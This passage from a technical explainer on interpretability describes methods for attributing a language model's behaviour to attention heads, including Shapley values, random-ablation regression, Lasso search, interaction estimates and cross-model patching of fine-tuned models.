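Gong and colleagues also found evidence for a gradual response. They reduced the name-mover heads' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the extra loss from disabling a backup head. The average loss rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These backups already have a small effect in the intact model, and they respond to even a partial reduction in the name-mover heads' outputs.

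But a straight line doesn't show that a component was opposing the earlier one all along. In the "either suffices" version of the three-head example, B's effect is 3(1 − a), where a is the state of A. B is a pure reserve, contributing nothing while A is fully on, but its effect still rises in a straight line as A weakens. The slope measures how B responds to A, not whether B opposes the answer, supports it or does nothing in the intact model.

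The IOI heads differ in this respect. In the intact model, heads 10.7 and 11.2 have removal effects of −1.25 and −0.36 logits, so they work against the answer, as Ahmad and colleagues propose. Head 10.2 has a removal effect of only +0.05, which rises to 0.31 without the name-mover heads. It looks much more like the quiet backup that Gong and colleagues describe, even though its response is also a straight line.

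The accounts still differ over components that do not respond near the intact state and start to contribute only after a large loss. Gong and colleagues allow for such components, while Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that one would contradict their account. Ahmad and colleagues found none among the ten IOI heads, but they say their results don't rule them out elsewhere. The check at doses of +½ and −½ lies between the fitted points, so it shows that the response is smooth but not that a straight line is the only curve that fits.

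The fixed slopes would let a researcher convert a share measured with one replacement value into the share for another. With a slope of −0.886, for instance, head 10.7 contributes 0.886 logits more when the name-mover heads are at the midpoint than when they are intact, and 1.77 more when they have their partner outputs.

This works only between λ = +1 and −1, and ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. Suppose a component's output is a single number, 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. Setting it to zero on the first prompt gives a dose of −2, which is further from normal than the partner's output. Replacing head 9.6's output with its mean gives a median dose close to 0, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose falls outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs. Most of the IOI heads they measured no longer follow their lines at larger doses.

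## Dividing the change among heads by ablating many random subsets

The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the heads involved, so the shares always sum to 100%. Removal instead credits a head with its whole interaction with the rest of the model, and recovery credits it with none. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every subset of heads, so researchers estimate it, or a related average, by ablating random subsets.

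### The Shapley value

Suppose a researcher switches the heads from "before" to "after" one at a time, in some order. Each head changes the score by a certain amount when its turn comes, which is its marginal contribution in that order. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For n heads,

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain head i, and |S| is the number of heads in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the heads in S come before i.

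The heads' marginal contributions in any one order add up to v(all) − v(none), because each step starts from the score where the previous step ended. The heads' average contributions across orders therefore add up to the same total. A single head's share can still be negative or exceed 100%.

The Shapley value has three other properties. Two heads that make the same difference to every set get the same value, and a head that never changes the score gets zero. When two scores are added, each head's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores, so averaging over prompts before or after the calculation gives the same result when the score is in logits. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

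The three-head example has only six orders. Each cell lists the contributions of A, B and C in logits.

| Order of switching | Both needed: A, B, C | Either suffices: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| A, C, B | 0, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| C, A, B | 0, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| B, A, C | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1 |
| B, C, A | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1 |
| C, B, A | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1 |
| Average | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 |

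The shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% in both versions, the same as integrated gradients gave when all heads moved together. If both heads are needed, the 3 logits are credited to whichever of A and B comes second, and if either suffices, to whichever comes first. Each comes first in half of the orders, so A and B get the same average credit in both versions, and the Shapley value can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

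A head's share can mispredict the effect of an intervention. Removing A from the complete set loses 3 logits if both heads are needed and none if either suffices, but A's Shapley value is 1.5 in both cases.

In this example, A's Shapley value lies halfway between its recovery and removal effects, but that is true only when all interactions are between pairs. If a change of 3 logits requires three heads together, each head has a recovery effect of 0 and a removal effect of 3. The midpoint is 1.5, but each head's Shapley value is 1.

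The values also depend on how the heads are grouped. Suppose a researcher treats two of those three heads as a single unit, perhaps because they share keys and values. Both of the resulting units are needed, so each gets 1.5 logits, whereas the two merged heads had a total of 2 logits when counted separately. A Shapley share for a set of heads is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it is the sum of the heads' separate values or the value of the set as one unit.

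### Sampling orders instead of testing every subset

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model. They had fine-tuned it on English data only and suspected that some heads were harming its performance in other languages. They used accuracy on 512 examples in the target language as the score and disabled heads by zeroing their outputs.

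They replaced the average over all orders with an average over randomly drawn ones. Each order gives one marginal contribution for every head and takes about one evaluation per head. In the three-head example, A's contribution is 0 or 3 logits with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1.5 logits. After 100 random orders, the standard error of A's value would be 0.15 logits.

A language model has many more heads, and each evaluation requires running hundreds of examples, so Held and Yang added two shortcuts. In the first, truncation, they start from the intact model, remove heads in random order, and stop once fewer than half remain. They chose this to give more weight to a head's effect when most of the network is present.

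The truncated values need not add up to the whole change. Suppose A and B belong to a large model, and the average includes only the measured contributions. If A is removed in the first half of the removals, the chance that B has already gone is 25% on average. If both heads are needed, A's value is then 75% of 3, or 2.25 logits. If either head is enough, it is 0.75. The values for A and B therefore sum to 4.5 logits in the first case and 1.5 in the second, although the pair accounts for 3 in both. Truncation moves the values towards removal effects.

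The second shortcut is to stop sampling a head once its sign is clear. Held and Yang use a bound on the error of an average, the empirical Bernstein bound:

|estimate − true value| ≤ s · √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t.

Here t is the number of samples, s is their standard deviation, R is the assumed range of the contributions and δ is the allowed probability of error. They set R to 1 and δ to 0.1, and they stop sampling a head when the estimate minus the bound is above zero, since the head is then unlikely to be harmful. If a head adds 1 percentage point of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, they could stop after about 1,200 samples.

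Even with both shortcuts, the calculation took several days on one GPU and about 100 times as many arithmetic operations as a gradient-based ranking.

### Do the estimated values find harmful heads?

Held and Yang removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence and changed nothing else in the model. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they removed between four and nine heads per language. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 percentage points over 15 languages. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy in almost every language.

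The largest gain came in a second task, part-of-speech tagging, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so only about 7 of the 12.4 points depend on choosing the right heads. In seven of the 13 languages, no head had a clearly negative value and the model was unchanged.

One head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 XNLI languages. Held and Yang take this as a sign that the head has a function specific to Swahili. But the head seems to matter little for Swahili in practice. When they removed the heads with negative values for English, which probably included this one, Swahili accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%.

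They also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those with the lowest values. Averaged over all stages, the model kept 1.6 points more accuracy with the truncated estimates than with plain random orders, and 0.6 points more than with a gradient-based ranking. Truncation may help because it measures heads in a nearly complete model, which is where pruning starts. Early stopping may also have helped by putting more of the computation into the uncertain heads, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

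Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same approach to study which heads handle which English grammatical constructions. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which also have 144 heads each, on 67 constructions by having the models pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. For each construction, they calculated a value for each of the 144 heads, then grouped constructions with similar values. Several groups matched categories from linguistics, such as the rules for where words like "ever" can appear. Disabling the ten heads with the highest values for a construction, 7% of the total, was enough to cause a large drop in accuracy.

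Fekete and Bjerva stop sampling a head as soon as its value is clearly positive or clearly negative, which leaves the size of the value uncertain. When sampling stops, the error bound is only just smaller than the estimate, so the true value could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The bound is conservative and the actual errors are probably smaller, but this stopping rule is better suited to finding harmful heads than to stating that a head accounts for 12% of a change.

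### Regression on random ablations

Researchers can also ablate many random subsets and fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the list of components left on. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for component attribution via regression. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components, set their weights to zero and record the score. Repeat this many thousands of times.
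2. Let x_i be 1 if component i was on in a run and 0 if it was off. Find the constant b and the weights w_i for which b + Σ w_i x_i comes closest to the recorded scores, measured by squared error.
3. Draw new subsets, predict their scores with the formula and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

The third step makes the attribution testable. Shah and colleagues check how well a sum of separate weights predicts the effects of joint ablations not used in the fit. The single-head methods in earlier sections measure each head's effect but don't check whether the effects add up.

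Their components are smaller than attention heads. In GPT-2 they used 64,512 weight vectors from the attention and MLP layers, and in Phi-2, a larger language model, they used 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors. The procedure would be the same for heads.

Each GPT-2 run ablated 2.5% of the components while the model predicted the next words of short stories. With 200,000 runs per story, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores on new subsets was 0.85. For Phi-2, which answered yes/no questions about a passage, the average correlation was 0.66 with 100,000 runs. Squaring these correlations suggests that the formula captures roughly 72% of the variation in the score for GPT-2 and 44% for Phi-2. The rest may come from interactions between components or from error in the fitted weights.

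Regression did much better than adding up single ablations in an image classifier with 22,720 components. With 5% of the components ablated, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR, the regression method, and 0.34 for the sum of single-ablation effects. One would expect this gap if a component's effect changes once many others are ablated.

Accurate predictions for random subsets don't guarantee accurate predictions for a hand-picked set, because a random subset consists mostly of unimportant components. Shah and colleagues therefore also used the weights to choose which components to disable for a specific effect. In the image classifier, disabling eight components chosen this way cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with almost no effect on other classes, so the weights can guide targeted interventions at least in this image model.

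### What a fitted weight measures

The weights depend on how many components the researcher ablates at a time. Suppose each head stays on with probability p, independently of the others. With enough runs, the fitted weight for head i is then

w_i = average score with i on − average score with i off.

This is the head's marginal effect, averaged over random states of all the other heads. Shah and colleagues instead ablate a fixed number of components, so the choices of which to ablate aren't quite independent, but this makes little difference with tens of thousands of components.

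If an effect of 3 logits requires all three heads, switching one on produces the effect only when the other two are already on. This happens with probability p², so each head's weight is 3p². If any one of the three is enough, switching one on produces the effect only when the other two are off, so each weight is 3(1 − p)².

| Fraction of heads kept on | All needed: each weight | All needed: sum | Any one suffices: each weight | Any one suffices: sum |
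|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 7.29 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Close to 100% | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all rates | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The whole change is 3 logits in both cases, but the weights don't sum to 3 at any of the four rates. Near 0%, the weights are the heads' recovery effects, and near 100%, they are the heads' removal effects. Averaging the weights over all rates from 0 to 100% gives the Shapley values, which do sum to 3.

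At a rate of 50%, the weights, like the Shapley value, can't separate the two mechanisms. At 90%, the weights for the two mechanisms differ by a factor of 81. A high rate is therefore more informative about what a small ablation would do, but it also moves the weights further from being shares of a whole.

Shah and colleagues fitted the weights for a small image classifier with 10% of its components off. The correlation fell from 0.74 on new subsets of the same size to 0.70 with 12.5% off and 0.68 with 15% off. This gradual decline suggests that the weights remain useful at nearby rates, but it gives no reason to trust them when half of the components are off.

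### Finding a few important heads with few runs

COAR needs far more runs than there are components. Bair and colleagues wanted to find the heads that matter most for a capability in far fewer runs than there are heads, so they borrowed compressed sensing from signal processing. This technique reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements, provided that nearly all the numbers are close to zero.

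They make two assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that only a few heads matter much for the task. The second, additivity, is that the effect of ablating several of these heads together is about the sum of their separate effects. They claim only that this approximation is good enough for the few important heads, not that it holds for all heads, and they treat interactions as noise.

Let y_i be the accuracy in run i, and let Φ_ij be 1 if head j was off in that run and 0 if it was on. With M runs, they look for the constant β₀ and the effects x_j that minimise

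(1/2M) · Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ · Σ_j |x_j|.

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the recorded accuracies. On its own, it couldn't determine the effects of 1,024 heads from 100 runs, because countless combinations of effects would fit perfectly. The second part penalises every effect that isn't zero, so most effects are estimated as exactly zero. This method is called the Lasso. Bair and colleagues then pick the five heads with the most negative effects. The penalty also pulls the remaining effects towards zero, so they can rank heads but don't measure each head's share of the change.

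The choice of which heads to turn off in each run, called a mask, matters when there are so few runs. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, the selected setting was 100 runs with 2% of the heads off, or about 20 heads at a time. If each head were turned off at random with 2% probability, about 136 of the 1,024 heads would never be off in 100 runs, and the regression could not estimate their effects. Bair and colleagues therefore balance the masks so that each head is off about equally often, here about twice.

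At this rate, the method hardly tests whether the heads' effects add up. Twenty heads form 190 pairs, so 100 runs cover at most 19,000 of the model's 523,776 pairs, or less than 4%. Two heads that can each replace the other would usually both look unimportant, because the method almost never disables them together. The additive formula is workable at this low rate mainly because the model stays close to intact, so each head's effect is nearly the effect of removing it alone.

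### Results in six models

Bair and colleagues searched for the heads responsible for maths, coding, swearing and rhyming in three Llama and three Qwen models. They excluded a few heads whose removal harms almost every task, then disabled the top five of the rest. The table gives the results on the GSM8K maths problems, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the intact model's accuracy.

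| Model | Accuracy when intact (%) | Points lost | Fraction of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points in each of the six models, so the damage isn't a general loss of ability.

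The maths results don't clearly support the claim by Bair and colleagues that larger models concentrate capabilities in fewer heads. Llama-3.2-1B loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy of the three Llama models, but it starts with the lowest accuracy and loses the largest fraction of it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because five heads are 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

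Results on the other capabilities vary more. Disabling the five coding heads lowered the score on a set of basic Python problems by 11.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 36.0 points, to zero, in Qwen-2.5-14B. Disabling the swearing heads reduced the number of profanities in answers to 12 prompts by 80% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 33% in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the standard deviation was 30 points. On questions about hazardous knowledge, no search method found heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a comparably large effect.

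In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, 15.13 and 16.21, account for most of the loss in maths performance. Disabling only these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified both heads and found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second. The search used only accuracy and still found the same heads, which is good evidence that it can find real parts of a mechanism.

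Bair and colleagues describe the heads they found as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept the task's heads and disabled most of the others, and the model performed poorly. So the removal share is high and the recovery share is low. The low recovery share is unsurprising, because a model that has lost most of its heads may be unable to process the question at all, but it does show that five heads do not contain the whole capability.

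### How much computation the method saves

An alternative is a greedy search, which disables each head in turn, keeps off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5 × 1,024 model evaluations. A shorter version tests each head once and takes the top five.

| Method | Evaluations | GSM8K points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 |
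| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Lasso, random masks | 200 | 39.5 |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 100 | 48.4 |

In this comparison, balanced masks match the short search with about a tenth as many evaluations, and reach 87% of the greedy search's effect with about a fiftieth as many. However, the 48.4 seems to come from a favourable run, as the average over three seeds was 40.6.

The evaluation counts also appear to exclude the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues try several numbers of runs and several ablation rates, and keep the combination whose top five heads do the most damage when ablated. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three rates. If every combination needs its own runs, that is 1,800 evaluations, more than testing each head once. The saving is clear only if settings carry over between tasks or models, or if the number of heads is much larger.

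### Estimating interactions as well

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also begin with random ablations, but they fit a model that can represent interactions. They write the score as

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of heads in both S and T),

where T runs over all groups of heads, including the empty one. This is a Fourier expansion, and each coefficient F(T) belongs to one group. In the three-head example, the coefficients of A and B are −0.75 each in both versions. The coefficient of the pair is +0.75 when both heads are needed and −0.75 when either suffices, so its sign separates the two mechanisms.

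Butler and colleagues also give formulas for converting the coefficients into other measures. A head's Shapley value depends only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of heads, which also explains why it is the same for both versions. Multiplying the head's own coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, the average marginal effect when each of the other heads is on half the time. For A, both values are 1.5.

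There are far too many groups to estimate every coefficient separately. ProxySPEX first trains a stand-in for the language model that is cheap to run:

1. Disable random subsets and record the scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these results. A decision tree predicts the score by asking a few questions in sequence, such as whether A is on and then whether B is on. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.
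3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keep the largest ones.
4. Optionally, re-estimate these coefficients from the recorded scores.

A tree captures an interaction by splitting on one head after another, so it finds the interaction more easily if some of the heads involved also matter on their own or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues checked whether important groups tend to contain smaller important groups by examining the largest coefficients in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On average, more than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member from an important group were also important. The members were words and image patches, so this is indirect evidence about attention heads. In simulations where important groups had no important subgroups, the trees did poorly.

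### Interactions between heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three blocks of three layers each, at the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads per block. For each block, they measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

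They then used the fitted formula to decide which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. Choosing heads with the formula that included interactions preserved more accuracy than using a Lasso without interactions or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. This held in all three blocks and at every number of heads kept. It is fairly direct evidence that interactions matter when a large part of a layer is missing, although with 111 questions, one answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

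Interactions made up a larger part of the fitted formula in later blocks, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Since these heads run in parallel, their interactions must arise in the components that process their combined output.

Some of the interaction between heads may also come from the experiment itself. After disabling heads, Butler and colleagues scale up the remaining outputs in the layer to compensate. If 16 of 32 heads remain, they double each remaining output. Turning one head on or off then changes the strength of all the others in its layer, which produces interactions within the layer even if later components only add up the outputs. They used the same scaling in all three blocks, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions increase with depth.

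The researchers also searched each block separately, so the results cover interactions between neighbouring layers but not between distant ones, such as layers 2 and 31. In the IOI circuit, such a search would miss the effect of layer 5 on the name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10.

### Comparing the two methods

Bair and colleagues ran both methods on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B and disabled the five heads that each one ranked highest.

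| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K points lost | Arithmetic points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The Lasso achieved almost the same effect with fewer evaluations and more than ten times as many heads to choose from. So finding a few heads with large separate effects doesn't require estimating interactions.

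The table doesn't establish which method is better, because some differences in the conditions favour ProxySPEX and others favour the Lasso. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain both 15.13 and 16.21. This made its task much easier, but it also restricted the other three heads to those layers. ProxySPEX also had only 500 evaluations, whereas Butler and colleagues used 5,000 for a block of this size. The Lasso's result is uncertain too. In a separate test with 300 evaluations, Bair and colleagues report an average loss of 52.4 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with 41.1 here.

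The comparison also doesn't test how well ProxySPEX captures interactions between heads, which is what it was designed to do. Disabling the top five heads tests how well a method finds the most damaging heads, and two heads with large separate effects already cause most of the damage to maths. Backup heads like those in the IOI circuit would be harder for the Lasso to find. To test whether interactions improve the attribution, a researcher could give both methods the same heads and the same runs, then compare their predictions for new subsets, as Shah and colleagues did for COAR.

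## Crediting heads with a change made by training

When further training has changed a model's score, the researcher compares the base model ("before") with the tuned model ("after") on the same prompt. The gain is the tuned model's score minus the base model's score. A set's recovery share is the fraction of this gain that appears when the researcher copies the set from the tuned model into the base model. Its removal share is the fraction that disappears when the researcher copies the set from the base model into the tuned model.

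The recovery experiment keeps the base model's MLPs, while the removal experiment keeps the tuned ones. A set's removal share is therefore now 100% minus the recovery share of everything outside the set, including the MLPs and embeddings, rather than of the other heads alone.

The total gain also includes a part that heads can't produce. In the earlier fine-tuning example, all the heads together account for 3 of the 5 logits gained. A set of heads that adds 2 logits therefore accounts for 40% of the total gain, but 67% of the part that comes through heads.

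*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) measures how much of a training gain a set of heads can recover in models that compare two images. The experimenters copied only the attention weights of chosen heads, at the positions of the second image, from a trained model into its base model. Training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 34.8 percentage points, and the copied weights recovered 34.5% of this gain, or 12 points. Training with two other random seeds gave shares of 46.6% and 51.4%. Random sets of heads recovered between −4% and 7%. The chosen heads clearly matter, but the share can vary by 17 percentage points between training runs that differ only in their seed.

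### Copying outputs and copying weights

Taking a head "from the tuned model" can mean copying its output or copying its weights. The results can be completely different.

Suppose an early MLP writes a number x to the residual stream, and a later head multiplies it by w and carries it to the last position. Nothing else affects the answer, so the score is w · x. In the base model, x is 1 and w is 2, so the score is 2. Training changes the MLP so that x becomes 3 but leaves the head's weights unchanged, which raises the score to 6.

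| Copied into the base model | Score | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| The head's output | 6 | 100% |
| The head's weights | 2 | 0% |
| The MLP's weights | 6 | 100% |

When the researcher copies outputs, the head gets all the credit even though training never changed it, because its output changed only in response to its input. Copying outputs shows where the gain passes through, and copying weights shows which of the trained changes produce it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction between copying outputs from one model to another, which identifies where information takes effect (for example, where several signals come together), and copying weights, which is a way to look for the source.

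Training often changes both a head's weights and its input. Suppose a score is w × x, and w rises from 2 to 3 while x rises from 1 to 2, so the score rises from 2 to 6. Changing only the weight raises the score to 3, which is 25% of the gain, and changing only the input raises it to 4, which is 50%. The last 25% is an interaction that appears only when both change. *Seen but Unsaid* separated the effects of weights and inputs in this way. It computed one set of attention weights from the base model's query and key matrices and the trained model's inputs, computed another from the trained model's matrices and the base model's inputs, and inserted each set into the base model.

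Researchers can also restore some of a tuned model's old weights and measure the removal share, which is the fraction of the change that disappears. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tuned a transformer on new facts until its accuracy on old facts collapsed, then restored one group of weights at a time and measured how much of the shift in the final hidden states disappeared. Restoring the value and output matrices of the attention layers removed 84% of the shift, the query and key matrices 11%, and the embeddings and normalisation weights together 3%. The model had no MLPs, so the embeddings and normalisation weights were the only weights outside attention that could account for the shift. The shares measure the shift in hidden states, not the loss of accuracy.

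One training method changes only the attention heads. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze every weight in the model and trained a single number β per head, which multiplies that head's output by 1 + β. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B to recognise phishing links with 100 examples, changing one of its 512 heads raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and changing five raised it by about 4.

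Copying weights would credit these heads with all of the gain, since nothing else differs between the two models. Copying outputs could also credit later heads whose input changed but whose weights did not. Models trained this way would therefore be a good test of how much credit output copying gives to heads that training did not change.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies outputs from one model to another on the same prompt. The prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gives the right object in 66% of cases, against 14% by chance.

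Two versions tuned only on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reach 82%. Goat-7B was tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Prakash and colleagues tuned FLoat-7B on the same data without LoRA. They also tested Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations.

They first traced the task in Llama-7B to a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

- Structure readers collect information about the part of the text that describes a box.
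- Position detectors find the position of the object in question.
- Position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
- Value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy its name to the output.

They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model (%) | Accuracy, circuit only (%) |
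|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 |

The original circuit keeps 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy and 88% of FLoat-7B's. These percentages are of total accuracy, most of which the base model already had. The circuit's accuracy rose by 7 points in one model and 6 in the other, while each full model's rose by 16, so the circuit accounts for 44% and 38% of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit in the two arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original 72.

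Copying the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B tested which step was responsible for the gain. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the level of the tuned models, a recovery share of about 100%. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also produced a large improvement. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the transmitters act through the value fetchers.

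Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, mainly by improving how the value fetchers use positions. The existence of the mechanism before tuning has good support, since each group of heads does the same job in all four models. The role of the value fetchers is less certain because they come last in the chain, like the head in the example above, so their outputs contain every improvement made earlier. The result for the position transmitters shows that some of the gain exists before the value fetchers act. Prakash and colleagues also suggest that the better outputs come partly from heads outside the original circuit. Copying only the value fetchers' weights would show how much training changed those heads.

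### Strengthened and corrupted heads in the IOI task

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the IOI task itself for 1 to 100 epochs. At each stage they searched for the circuit again and compared the new circuit with the original IOI circuit, run inside the tuned model.

| Epochs | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, new circuit | Gap between new and original circuit |
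|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

Chhabra and colleagues attribute the gap to heads that joined the circuit during training. After three epochs, the original heads reach 9.30 logits, up from 3.10 before training. This rise is 74% of the circuit's improvement, and the new heads supply the other 26%. After 100 epochs, the original heads account for 98%. These shares also include any contribution from the MLPs and embeddings, which stay in their tuned state throughout.

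Most of the gain therefore runs through heads that already did the task. Name-mover head 9.9 attended less to the repeated subject and wrote the correct name more strongly. Backup head 10.10 became a regular name-mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits in three epochs. The negative name-mover heads, which work against the correct answer, also grew stronger.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers, including a dataset in which each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier. After three epochs the model still slightly preferred "Mary" on a typical prompt, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the text. The name-mover heads had stopped copying. They traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now discouraged attention to both names instead of just one. A researcher who copied only the outputs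 of the name-mover heads would have wrongly attributed the damage to those heads.

In a second dataset, the sentence ended with the repeated subject, "John", instead of "Mary". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name-mover heads now favoured "John", and the negative name-mover heads switched to suppressing "John".

Chhabra and colleagues found this switch surprising and describe it as a change in what the heads do, but it might not require any change to those heads. McDougall and colleagues had shown that head 10.7 suppresses whichever earlier token the model is currently predicting, so once the model predicts "John", the same weights should suppress "John". Putting the base model's weights for these heads back into the tuned model would test this explanation.

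Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism in both cases and made it stronger than before.

### Swapping weights token by token

Copying a head's output overwrites everything the head received from earlier layers. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, wanted to know which tuned components retrieve a newly learned fact, so they swapped weights and left the residual stream alone. Their method can use different weights at each token position:

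1. Before the model processes a token, put the tuned versions of the chosen weight matrices into the pretrained model.
2. Run the model on that token, using the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.
3. Store the new keys and values, put the pretrained matrices back and go on to the next token.

For component c at token t, a switch γ determines the weights:

weights of c at t = tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, pretrained weights if γ_c(t) = 0.

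Later tokens attend to the stored keys and values even if they are processed with pretrained weights, so information from a grafted position can still reach the end of the sentence.

Nief and colleagues used four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They generated 1,000 film records and turned each into ten training texts: five short articles, two questions with answers and three one-sentence statements. In the main dataset, the actors were real and the films invented. After training, the model had to name the co-star when given prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

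In the first experiments, they swapped all of a model's weights at the chosen positions.

| Positions with tuned weights | Accuracy on the test sentence |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the tuned model in all four models |
| All positions except these | Near zero in all four models |
| Last token only | Much better in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| All positions except the last token | Near zero in three models, much better in GPT-2 XL |

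The first two rows show that the actor's name and the last token together have recovery and removal shares of nearly 100%. Nief and colleagues describe two routes. On the "enrichment" route, the tuned weights add the fact to the stream while the model processes the actor's name, and ordinary mechanisms pass it on. On the "recall" route, pretrained weights process the name, and the tuned weights then retrieve the fact at the last token.

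Nief and colleagues report that either route can be enough on its own, depending on the model and the sentence. The last row of the table shows that enrichment alone failed on this sentence in three of the four models. It worked best in GPT-2 XL, where they suspect that other tokens before the last one also pick up the fact.

The results were similar with invented actors, and with real films whose casts the researchers had shuffled to contradict what the model had already learned. In a less artificial test, they tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rephrasings of each article. The two positions together again came close to the tuned model, but either one alone was weaker.

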